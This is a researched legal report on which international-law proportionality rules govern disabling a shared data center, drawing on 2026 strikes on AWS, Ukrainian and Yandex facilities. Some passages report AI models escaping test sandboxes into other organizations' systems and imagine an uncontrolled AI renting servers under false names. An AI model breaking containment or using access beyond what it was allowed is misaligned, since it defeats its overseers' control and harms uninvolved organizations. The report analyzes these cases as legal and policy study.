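# Proportionality in self-defense, countermeasures, necessity and humanitarian law when a shared data center is disabled

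## The four rules and the problem of the shared data center

A data center is a building that houses computers and their power, cooling and network equipment, and that runs software and stores data for people who are mostly elsewhere. Some data centers serve a single company, but many serve thousands of customers at once, so a hospital's records system, a payroll service and an AI developer's models can all run in the same building. Suppose one of these customers becomes a danger to a foreign state, for example because an AI system in the building is breaking into that state's power grid, or because an army at war with that state is planning operations on rented servers there. The foreign state may want to disable the data center, but much of the harm to that customer would also reach the others.

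No treaty deals specifically with that situation. Four general rules of international law limit the harm the state may cause, and lawyers call three of them "proportionality". The rules come from different bodies of law and compare different things, so harm to a bystander can count heavily under one rule and barely at all under another. In his essay *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, written for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war center at the US military academy at West Point, the international lawyer Michael Schmitt explains the various meanings of proportionality and warns legal advisers against applying one body of law's version under another.

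In this report, a takedown is any act that stops all or part of a data center from working, from a remote suspension to a missile strike. The acting state carries out the takedown, the host state is where the data center is located, and a third state is any other state whose people or services suffer from the takedown. Uninvolved users are the data center's customers and the people who depend on them, provided they have no part in the activity the acting state wants to stop.

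### How tenants share a building

A cloud provider owns the servers and rents out their capacity. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, so two unrelated customers may be using the same processor. Providers also spread each customer's files over many drives, and each drive holds pieces of many customers' files. They move workloads between servers to balance the load or make repairs, so a customer's workload often has no fixed location in the building. Large AI training runs are a partial exception, because they usually occupy a large block of specialized chips for weeks, and an outsider could in principle locate that block on a floor plan. But the block typically shares its electricity supply and cooling plant with neighboring equipment.

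The number of other customers a takedown affects therefore depends on where in this stack the acting state intervenes. The provider can suspend one account without disrupting the others. A hacker might manage the same with deep enough access and reliable knowledge of which virtual machines to stop. Cutting the power to a hall takes every customer in it offline. Disabling the cooling has much the same effect a little later, because servers shut down or fail when they overheat. A missile adds physical destruction and possibly deaths among the staff. The provider and governments that can give it orders mostly control the most selective tools, so an acting state without help from either will tend to be left with the coarser ones.

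Providers group their data centers into regions, and a customer can pay to keep a second copy of its system running in another region. If one data center is disabled, a customer with a second copy may lose a few minutes of service, while one without may be offline until someone repairs the building, and may lose data permanently. If the dangerous tenant keeps copies too, a takedown can hurt all the other tenants without stopping the dangerous one. Some of the provider's own software, such as the service that checks passwords, may run in one region on behalf of several, so customers whose servers are untouched can still be locked out.

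### Why a state might want a takedown

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI researcher and two technology executives, makes the most explicit case for disabling foreign data centers. It argues that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival nears a decisive lead or risks losing control of what it builds. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its proposed measures escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then to strikes on the data centers themselves, which it considers probably unnecessary. Tenants of a shared data center rely on the same cooling and power. To limit the damage, the paper favors inspections that would distinguish destabilizing projects from data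 centers that only run consumer services, and it advises putting large AI data centers far from cities. Remote siting protects people who live near the building but does little for those who use its services from elsewhere.

A state might also act against an AI system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible responses into three classes. The lowest goes up to disrupting a single data center, and the middle one includes shutting down whole cloud regions. The highest extends to power supplies and accepts catastrophic collateral damage, probably affecting billions of people, to avert something worse. Disabling one shared data center is a minor step on this scale, but that ranking reflects the size of the imagined danger more than the harm to the center's other tenants. Gruetzemacher notes that containment across borders will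 require either coordination or unilateral violations of other countries' sovereignty, but does not take the geopolitical questions further.

Such plans are for hypothetical emergencies, but smaller incidents have happened. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, using accounts on other companies' services to do so. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Neither case came close to warranting a takedown. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests while it investigated. Still, the OpenAI case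 in particular makes it easy to imagine an AI agent working from ordinary accounts among unsuspecting customers. War supplies a much older motive for disabling a data center, which is to deprive enemy armed forces of the computing they rely on, and data centers came under attack in 2026.

### What each rule compares

The first rule governs force in self-defense. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". An armed attack is a use of force grave enough to trigger that right. The article does not contain the word "proportionality". That limit comes from custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has affirmed it several times. Schmitt writes in a Lieber Institute essay that a state may use the force "required to prevent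 an imminent armed attack or repel an ongoing one". The force is therefore judged against what is needed to stop the attack, and it does not have to match the attack in size or kind. Harm to uninvolved users matters when the defender has a choice. If two feasible options would both stop the attack, Schmitt holds that the defender must take the less harmful one. If only one option would work, the number of users it cuts off does not, on his account, make it disproportionate under this rule.

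Proportionality works differently for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, by which an injured state tries to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. Article 51 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (the ILC Articles) requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the original wrong and "the rights in question". The acting state therefore has to compare the measure with the injury it has already suffered. If that injury was small, even the only takedown strong enough to make the host state comply could be disproportionate. The Commission's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, adds that the position of other affected states may also be considered. If a clinic in a third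 state loses its booking system, that loss may therefore count as part of the third state's position.

The plea of necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation because it had no other way out of a serious danger. Article 25 of the ILC Articles requires that the act be the "only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which the acting state owes the obligation, "or of the international community as a whole". Read literally, this means that the plea fails once the impairment is serious, however great the danger the act was meant to avert. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes the defense in more relative terms, as the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". The two versions could give different results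 in the cases that worry people about AI. If an uncontrolled system threatens millions of lives and the only way to stop it would cripple the host state's health service, the plea fails on the literal reading but might succeed if the perils are compared.

The fourth rule comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict conduct hostilities. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Of the four texts, this is the only one that mentions civilians. The other three are written in terms of states, their rights and their interests, so harm to an uninvolved user of the data center counts only as part of a state's loss or as a reason to prefer one workable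 option over another. However, the humanitarian rule lists only deaths, injuries and damage to objects, and a payroll system that has merely stopped running does not clearly fall under any of these.

By coincidence, the humanitarian rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol, the countermeasures rule is in Article 51 of the ILC Articles, and self-defense is in Article 51 of the Charter. A reference to "proportionality under Article 51" could therefore mean any of the three.

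### The standing of the ILC Articles

The Articles on State Responsibility set out the rules on countermeasures and necessity. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to develop and codify international law, adopted them in August 2001. Because the Articles are not a treaty that states have ratified, they bind states only where they restate customary international law, which a lawyer has to show article by article.

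The countermeasures rule is fairly easy to establish as customary law. In a 2002 dispute over steel pipe, which the United Nations summarizes alongside the commentary, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that the Articles are not binding as such but that Article 51 sets out a recognized principle of customary law. It noted that the United States had accepted the principle. The International Court of Justice had already held, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that the effects of a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury. Manton says there is also a considerable body of case law on necessity. International courts and tribunals refer to the Articles often enough for the United Nations Secretary-General to compile their decisions, most recently in the 41-page report *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025).

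Governments have argued for years over whether to turn the Articles into a convention. The General Assembly's legal committee took up the question again in October and November 2025 (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*). The American delegate's *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (Thornton, 2025) called the Articles useful guidance and reported that some states wanted a conference to negotiate a treaty while others preferred to leave the text alone. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) ranked the Articles among the Commission's most important achievements. An adviser who relies on Article 25 or Article 51 therefore has respectable support, but should expect the other side to question whether a particular detail, or a sentence of the commentary, reflects what states accept as law.

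Special rules prevail over the Articles where they exist (Article 55), and the Articles do not affect the UN Charter (Article 59). Article 50 expressly preserves the Charter's ban on force, so a missile strike on a data center cannot be a countermeasure, even if it is proportionate to the injury.

### Two bodies of law on the use of force

Two of the four rules, self-defense and IHL, can apply to the same missile strike. Self-defense is part of *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force against another, and how much. IHL applies only once an armed conflict exists, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Schmitt observes in the Lieber Institute essay that decision-makers often treat the two proportionality tests as one, especially when events move fast.

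A strike can satisfy one test and fail the other. If a state starts a war with no legal justification and, on the first night, destroys a server hall that only the enemy's army uses, without hurting anyone or disabling any civilian system, the strike may be proportionate under IHL. It is still unlawful, because the state had no right to use force. The IHL test is also no looser for a state that is under armed attack. Such a state may meet the self-defense test by choosing the least destructive strike capable of stopping the attack. But if that strike also kills patients in hospitals that depend on the building, the civilian harm may still be excessive for the military advantage the state could expect.

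The humanitarian rule, the only one of the four that mentions civilians, applies only in armed conflict. A state that remotely disables a foreign data center in peacetime, without force amounting to an armed conflict, does not have to satisfy it. A patient whose hospital loses its records would then have to rely on the rights and interests of the patient's own state, or on human rights law, since Article 50 of the ILC Articles also forbids countermeasures that affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights.

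## Working out which rule applies to a takedown

An adviser reviewing a proposed takedown must work out which of the four rules applies before weighing the harm, because each rule applies only in certain circumstances and some takedowns fall under none of them. The natural first question is whether the host state consents, since clear consent makes most of the later questions unnecessary.

### Consent

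Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, a state that consents to another state's act cannot then treat the act as a wrong, provided it stays within the terms of the consent. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), requires the host state to actually express its consent, so the acting state may not presume it. The official who gives the consent must also have the authority to do so, and error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. A cloud provider's permission is not enough, because Article 20 concerns only the consent of states. In one of the commentary's examples, a state that lets foreign commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not agreed to troop transports. Similarly, a government that agrees to the suspension of one customer's virtual machines has not agreed to a power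 cut for the whole hall.

Consent affects only the state that gives it. If the takedown disables a neighboring country's tax system, that country can still object. Once the host state consents, the acting state no longer needs the law on countermeasures or necessity to justify the takedown to that state, so uninvolved users there lose whatever protection those rules would have given them. They have to rely on the host state's own courts and on human rights law.

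### Whether the takedown breaches any obligation

Self-defense, countermeasures and necessity justify or excuse acts that would otherwise be unlawful, so a state needs them only if its takedown breaches an obligation. A missile strike plainly does, but whether a remote shutdown does depends partly on a long-running dispute about sovereignty in cyberspace.

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides governments into three camps on sovereignty in cyberspace. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computers on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty. Most Western states hold that a violation requires some effect, such as physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes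 the same position. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

The first two camps reach the same result for most takedowns, because stopping computers from working is a loss of functionality, although a suspension of a few minutes might be too slight to count. On the British view, the host state would have to show a prohibited intervention, meaning coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. That is harder to show if the target is a private tenant's software.

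In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen find even more room for sabotage, arguing that a carefully designed US operation could corrupt China's AI training data without crossing any legal threshold. But they test the proposal only against the bans on force and intervention, and a French or African Union lawyer would object to the intrusion itself.

If a takedown breaches no international obligation, the acting state needs no legal excuse, and the limits on such excuses do not apply. This may be the case when a government orders a provider headquartered on its territory to close a foreign customer's account, depending on the state's trade and investment treaties. Contracts and domestic law would then govern any harm to other tenants.

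The sovereignty dispute also affects what the acting state can call wrongful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service runs an AI agent from the data center and uses it to copy a company's model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. The theft damages nothing, and the company's system keeps working. If the acting state denies that intrusion alone is unlawful, it cannot call the theft a wrongful act and, as Kurosaki observes, has no basis for countermeasures.

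Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to, and that even a reasonable mistake is probably no excuse. His example is a cyber countermeasure against one state that spreads and permanently disables systems in another. A state that cuts the power to a shared data hall would therefore gain little by arguing that it did not know a third state's land registry was running there.

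### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of official positions, found broad agreement that a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Destroying servers by disabling their cooling would probably qualify. An outage that breaks nothing is harder to classify. Singapore would treat a targeted cyber operation that caused a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack, and therefore also as force. France is more reluctant where the effects are limited or reversible. Schmitt and Pakkam think other states would be unlikely to treat a temporary denial of service as force if it caused only inconvenience.

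Harm to uninvolved users can affect whether a shutdown counts as a use of force, before any question of proportionality arises. Australia counts the indirect consequences that a state should reasonably expect, including damage to critical infrastructure. Norway thinks that sabotaging a banking system may amount to force if it causes widespread economic disruption. On those views, the same remote shutdown might be a minor intrusion if the data center hosts video games and a use of force if it hosts hospital and payment systems. A shutdown that is a use of force could not be a countermeasure.

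A state may use force on another's territory only with consent, with authorization from the UN Security Council, or in self-defense. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an authorization, so the argument is usually about self-defense, which requires an armed attack. Most states that have addressed the point follow the International Court of Justice in reserving that term for the gravest uses of force. Only the United States publicly treats every unlawful use of cyber force as an armed attack. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a state that has suffered less than an armed attack may respond only by non-forcible means.

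Governments also disagree about how early a victim may act. Australia allows force once the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. France requires an attack that is about to happen and rejects preventive self-defense, while the African Union calls the question controversial. None of these positions covers a rival that is merely building a powerful AI system. In their Lieber Institute essay, Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development amounts to an imminent armed attack on the United States. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues includes, as a last resort, strikes to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Such strikes would therefore lack a basis in self-defense.

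Whether a state can invoke self-defense can also depend on who attacked it. The International Court of Justice has suggested more than once that self-defense requires an attack by a state, or at least a state's substantial involvement. Brazil and the African Union apply that view to cyber operations. France broadly does too, though it invoked self-defense against the Islamic State group in Syria, a case it calls exceptional. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom accept self-defense against non-state actors. In their favor, Article 51 of the Charter does not specify who must carry out the attack, and NATO treated the attacks of September 11, 2001 as grounds for collective defense.

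Even if a private group can commit an armed attack, it operates from some state's territory, and a strike there also hits that state. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would allow the strike if the territorial state will not or cannot stop the attack. In a 2014 submission to a UN expert group, the United States said that a victim relying on this doctrine must first make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain the territorial state's consent, and must take reasonable measures to direct its action exclusively at the non-state actors. France rejects the doctrine in the cyber context, arguing that a state's failure or inability to stop attacks from its territory cannot create an exception to the ban on force. Schmitt and Pakkam consider France's reading legally reasonable but see a practical problem, because it leaves the victim of the most serious kind of cyber operation with only countermeasures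 or, perhaps, necessity.

### A wrongful act by the host state

Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has committed a wrongful act. The simplest case is a data center from which the host state's intelligence service unlawfully disrupts foreign networks. Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state unless the people concerned act on its instructions or under its direction or control. But a state can be responsible for failing to prevent private harm. In the commentary's example, a government is not responsible when private individuals seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

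A host state arguably breaches its duty of due diligence if it knows that a data center tenant is attacking foreign hospitals, could stop the attacks and does nothing. Schmitt suggests that the victim state may then direct a countermeasure at the private attacker. France and Brazil accept that a state's inaction can have legal consequences, but whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace remains controversial. A host state that didn't know about the attacks, or is already trying to remove the tenant, has probably done nothing wrong. The acting state therefore has good reason to share what it knows with the host state before it acts, and Article 52 of the ILC Articles requires it to demand compliance in any case. If the acting state wrongly concludes that the host state is at fault, it bears the risk of that mistake and may itself have acted unlawfully.

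In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Suriname's argument that its military threat in a dispute with Guyana was a lawful countermeasure. The tribunal said it was well established that countermeasures may not involve force, and cited Article 50 of the ILC Articles.

### Grave danger with no wrongdoer

Necessity does not depend on anybody's misconduct. As Schmitt notes, a state can invoke it even without knowing who is behind a hostile operation. But the conditions are strict. The acting state must establish the peril from the evidence reasonably available. Under the "only way" requirement, the plea fails if there is a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and cooperation with other governments counts as an alternative. If the host state could get the provider to suspend the account in time, the acting state cannot plead necessity. The plea also fails if the acting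 state contributed substantially to the danger, which could be a problem for a government whose own laboratory built the system.

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can ever excuse force. Two incidents give some support to the view that it can. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a private vessel carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. Lawyers usually cite the incident for self-defense, but the Commission regards it as a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force was quite different. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil it was spilling. No state protested, but the wreck lay outside territorial waters, so the bombing hit no state's territory, and Britain offered no legal justification.

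The ILC Articles give little support to the view that necessity can justify force. Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The commentary lists the prohibition of aggression among these norms. A state could still argue that a small, isolated strike is not aggression and that the rest of the ban on force is not peremptory. The commentary on Article 25 makes this argument difficult, because it leaves the use of force to the rules that specifically govern it. It also places forcible humanitarian intervention without UN authority outside the article. Schmitt concludes that necessity does not permit force, though the provision he cites, Article 50, deals only with countermeasures. The safer advice is that a forcible takedown cannot rest on necessity. A state that went ahead anyway would be hoping that other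 states would tolerate it, as they tolerated Britain's action in 1967.

### When humanitarian law applies

If the acting state and the host state are already fighting each other, IHL governs an attack on the data center. If they are not, the takedown may itself start an armed conflict. The 1949 Geneva Conventions apply to any armed conflict between two states, whether or not either has declared war. In *Tadić* (1995), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. On the usual reading, there is no minimum duration or number of casualties, so a single missile would be enough to start a conflict, and IHL would govern that strike. A minority of lawyers think the fighting must be more intense before IHL applies.

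A remote operation that destroys equipment might also start an armed conflict. One that only takes systems offline probably would not, but states have not agreed on this.

Violence between a state and a private group is an armed conflict only if it is protracted and the group is organized. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that if the state strikes the group on another state's territory without that state's consent, a conflict between the two states also arises, even if the group was the only target. Some states and scholars disagree.

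### An AI system outside anyone's control

Suppose an AI system has escaped from its developer, rented servers under false names in a shared data center, and is disrupting hospitals and power stations in the acting state. The rules on force and countermeasures developed around governments and organized groups of people, and this system belongs to neither.

If a state's own agency deployed the system, attribution is fairly simple. Schmitt considers a military unit's use of an autonomous tool attributable to its state, whether or not the unit could have foreseen the consequences. The law and cybersecurity researcher Nuno Marques argues that a state is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI-enabled cyber tools it deploys, even if nobody can explain how they reached their decisions. Both arguments depend on a state's decision to use the system, so they do not cover one that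 a private company built and lost control of. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were running in a company's own tests, so on the known facts their intrusion was not the act of any state.

Self-defense then faces several objections. States that deny that private groups can commit armed attacks will presumably say the same of a machine. States that accept that private groups can do so were mostly thinking of organizations such as al-Qaeda. O'Meara argues that a defender must attribute the armed attack to its author, whether a state or a non-state actor, and software that nobody directs may have no author in that sense. A supporter of self-defense could reply that Article 51 requires only that an armed attack "occurs". But an attack without an attacker resembles an industrial accident or a natural disaster, for which necessity is the more obvious plea. Even under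 the permissive American position, the victim is expected to try to confine its action to the non-state actor, which is difficult when the system shares processors and a power supply with other tenants.

Countermeasures are no easier to justify if the host state first learned of the system from the acting state. The host state is in breach only if it then fails to make reasonable efforts to deal with the system, so it is not in breach if it makes those efforts and they don't succeed.

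That leaves necessity, which may excuse a non-forcible takedown on strict terms. The hardest case is one where a blameless host state cannot stop the system and refuses consent, and only destroying the building would work. A strike would then have no lawful basis under France's position, though it might have one under the American position if the system counts as a non-state actor. A missile strike would also be subject to international humanitarian law, which permits attacks only on military objectives. A commercial data center that no armed force uses is hard to describe as a military objective, so the strike could be unlawful regardless of how much civilian harm it caused.

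### Rules that exclude each other and rules that apply together

A forcible takedown cannot be a countermeasure and, on the better view, cannot be justified by necessity. Self-defense and humanitarian law apply together. The commentary on Article 21 of the ILC Articles states that self-defense does not excuse a breach of humanitarian law.

The justifications also apply state by state. A countermeasure excuses the breach only toward the wrongdoing state. According to the commentary, indirect effects on third parties do not make a countermeasure unlawful unless the acting state breaches a separate obligation to them. In *Corn Products* (2008), a trade case against Mexico, a tribunal said that a countermeasure may affect a third party's interests but not its rights. If a private clinic abroad loses its booking service, probably only its interests are affected. If the takedown stops a third state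 from collecting taxes, most Western states would consider that interference with a governmental function, and the acting state would need a separate justification toward that third state, most likely necessity. Article 21 leaves open how self-defense applies to third states.

The main situations open the following rules:

| Situation | Rule or rules it opens | Main limit or doubt |
|---|---|---|
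| The host state validly consents | No justification needed toward the host state | Covers only what the host state agreed to; third states can still object |
| A remote takedown breaches no obligation | No justification needed | Depends on the sovereignty dispute |
| The host state commits an armed attack | Self-defense, plus IHL for a strike | Lesser uses of force do not qualify, except on the US view |
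| A private group commits an armed attack from the host state | Self-defense on the US view, plus IHL for a strike | France and Brazil reject "unwilling or unable" |
| The host state commits a lesser wrong, or knowingly tolerates the harm | Countermeasures | No force; due diligence is controversial in cyberspace |
| There is grave and imminent peril but no wrongdoer, as with an uncontrolled AI system | Necessity | Must be the only way; probably no force |
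| The two states are already in an armed conflict | IHL, alongside the limits on self-defense | The data center must be a military objective |
| The takedown also breaches an obligation to a third state | A separate justification toward that state, most likely necessity | A countermeasure against the host state does not cover it |

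## Listing who else the data center serves and what they would lose

Once an adviser knows which rule applies, the adviser can list the harm that each version of the takedown would do to uninvolved users. One list can serve all four tests if it is detailed enough. "Widespread disruption" is too vague for any of them, because a death, a wiped archive and a late taxi count very differently under different rules. Each entry should record the kind of harm, how directly the takedown would cause it, how long it would last and which state's people would suffer it.

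### Kinds of harm

A missile can kill or injure staff and people nearby, and the loss of a service can do the same to someone hundreds of kilometers away, for example if a doctor cannot look up a patient's allergies. Broken hardware covers the building, the servers, and the power and cooling equipment. Lost data means files that nobody can restore. It needs its own entry because data on a destroyed server may have a copy elsewhere, while a sudden power cut can corrupt files on a server that still works. Lost service means that a system stops for a time, even if its data is safe. Financial loss includes missed sales, frozen money and the cost of rebuilding. Inconvenience covers other disruptions, such as having to find a taxi without an app.

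One outage often causes several kinds of harm. A shop that cannot take cards for a day loses a service and, as a result, some sales. The adviser should link the two entries so that nobody counts the same loss twice. An outage can also be serious for one person and trivial for another. Losing a payment service would only annoy someone with a second bank card, but after Ukrainian drones hit data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, one customer complained of having no money for food because all of it was in Yandex's payment service, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

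A takedown directly stops or breaks servers, but most harm to uninvolved users comes later, through a chain of events. For example, the power fails, a hospital's records system stops, a nurse gives the wrong dose, and a patient dies. Such harm is harder to predict because any of the steps might not happen, but it can still be the worst item on the list. Multiplying the number of people exposed by each person's chance of being harmed gives a rough estimate of how many would be harmed.

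### The attacks of 2026

According to The Intercept, the first deliberate attacks on private companies' data centers in military history came in March 2026. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards a strike damaged a third in Bahrain, perhaps because a drone landed nearby. People in the Emirates could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. The Emirati data centers were still not working normally on March 11, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which mainly assesses the strikes under international humanitarian law.

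Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and network connections, so that a failure in one should not stop the others. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's September 15 announcement that it could not restore anything held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The company's Bahrain region was still offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

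Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Strikes on Kyiv on September 23 and 24 destroyed equipment that the hosting company CityHost was using and a data center that housed servers of another host, MiroHost. They also cut off subscribers of several internet providers. One provider expected to restore service by nine that evening, but CityHost and MiroHost could not give a date, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). In all, the attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

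Ukraine described its attack on Yandex as a response. Its drones hit data centers in Sasovo on the night of October 7, in Kaluga on October 9 and in Vladimir on October 11. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that these were three of the company's six data centers and that two of them shut down completely. The first two strikes apparently injured nobody, but users across Russia had trouble with mail, file storage, payments and taxi orders, and other organizations' systems also failed. Meduza's list of those affected includes a restaurant chain's app, news websites, St. Petersburg's airport, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood glucose.

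Key functions of all Yandex services were working again by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Some of its business customers permanently lost data. On November 10 Yandex announced that it could not restore 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud, which Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months.

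The struck sites also housed the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that two of the sites ran everyday cloud services alongside AI work. Yandex later moved all three supercomputers to a new location. Their condition is unclear, though Yandex evidently thought they were worth moving, but some cloud customers lost their files permanently. An acting state should not assume that a missile will damage the AI system more than the other services at the site.

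### An accident for comparison

A fire at the French cloud provider OVHcloud shows what the loss of one site can do in peacetime, when firefighters can work freely and nobody is attacking the provider's other buildings. The fire broke out in Strasbourg just after midnight on March 10, 2021, destroyed one of the four data centers there and damaged a second. OVHcloud cut the power to the whole site and restored the surviving servers over the following weeks. Nobody was hurt, but the internet monitoring firm Netcraft counted 3.6 million websites offline, and the studio behind the online game *Rust* permanently lost the data on 25 European game servers.

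The fire and the strikes on Yandex both destroyed data belonging to customers who had no part in any dispute, but neither seems to have killed anyone inside a data center. The fire is still a poor guide to casualties in a missile strike. Some of the Ukrainian data centers were in ordinary office buildings in Kyiv, where office workers with no connection to the servers were also at risk.

### How long the harm lasts and how far backups help

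Two numbers describe how well a customer's backups limit the harm. The recovery time is how long the customer needs to get the system running again, and the recovery point is the moment of the last usable copy. A clinic that backs up its records at midnight each day and loses its servers at 6 p.m. loses 18 hours of entries, even if it is running again by 7 p.m.

Backups can limit what a data center's customers lose in a strike. On September 25 a strike in Kyiv damaged a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, which said that all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day another strike in Kyiv forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels, Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported. Yandex customers who had used the company's cloud backup tools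 lost no data. By December 2 Yandex had also restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

A backup helps only if it survives the takedown. Some OVHcloud customers had paid for backups that were stored in the building that burned. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that keeping copies in several zones was not enough in Bahrain, because the damage spanned more zones than AWS had designed its services to withstand. A copy in another country would have survived, but some customers cannot keep one because their governments require certain data to stay in the country.

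Repeated strikes can also overwhelm backups that could have handled one. After the attack on Sasovo, Yandex moved workloads to its other data centers and warned that customers might have trouble starting new servers (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Ukraine then hit two more of the company's data centers within three days. An adviser who reviews each strike separately, assuming each time that the remaining sites will take over, will underestimate the campaign's total harm.

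### Which state's people bear the harm

The countermeasures and necessity rules are written in terms of states, so the list has to sort harm by country. The data center's location is a poor guide to which countries are harmed. After the Yandex strikes, people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems, though none of these six states was fighting Ukraine.

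A provider's nationality can also lead an adviser to overstate the harm. MiroHost is a Ukrainian company, but its founder said that about 95% of its clients operated outside Ukraine and that their services continued as usual. An adviser who assumed that all of MiroHost's customers depended on the Kyiv data center would have counted about twenty times too many affected customers.

For each affected state, the adviser should also separate private losses, such as a missed taxi booking, from public ones, such as the failure of a national payment system.

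### Why outsiders rarely know who is inside

Providers do not publish lists of which customers are in which building, partly for security reasons. Public internet addresses reveal some of the websites in a provider's network, but often not the building they run from, and little about internal systems such as hospital records. Many tenants also host other customers. CityHost, for example, sold hosting to other businesses from equipment in a Kyiv data center, so even a complete list of the building's direct customers would have named CityHost but not its clients.

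A provider may not know what its customers are doing. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to providers, and the outlet had earlier reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their services. It is also hard to tell whom a data center serves from its location. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. The United States, by contrast, generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on military premises, so Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the most sensitive US operations relied on the Gulf data centers.

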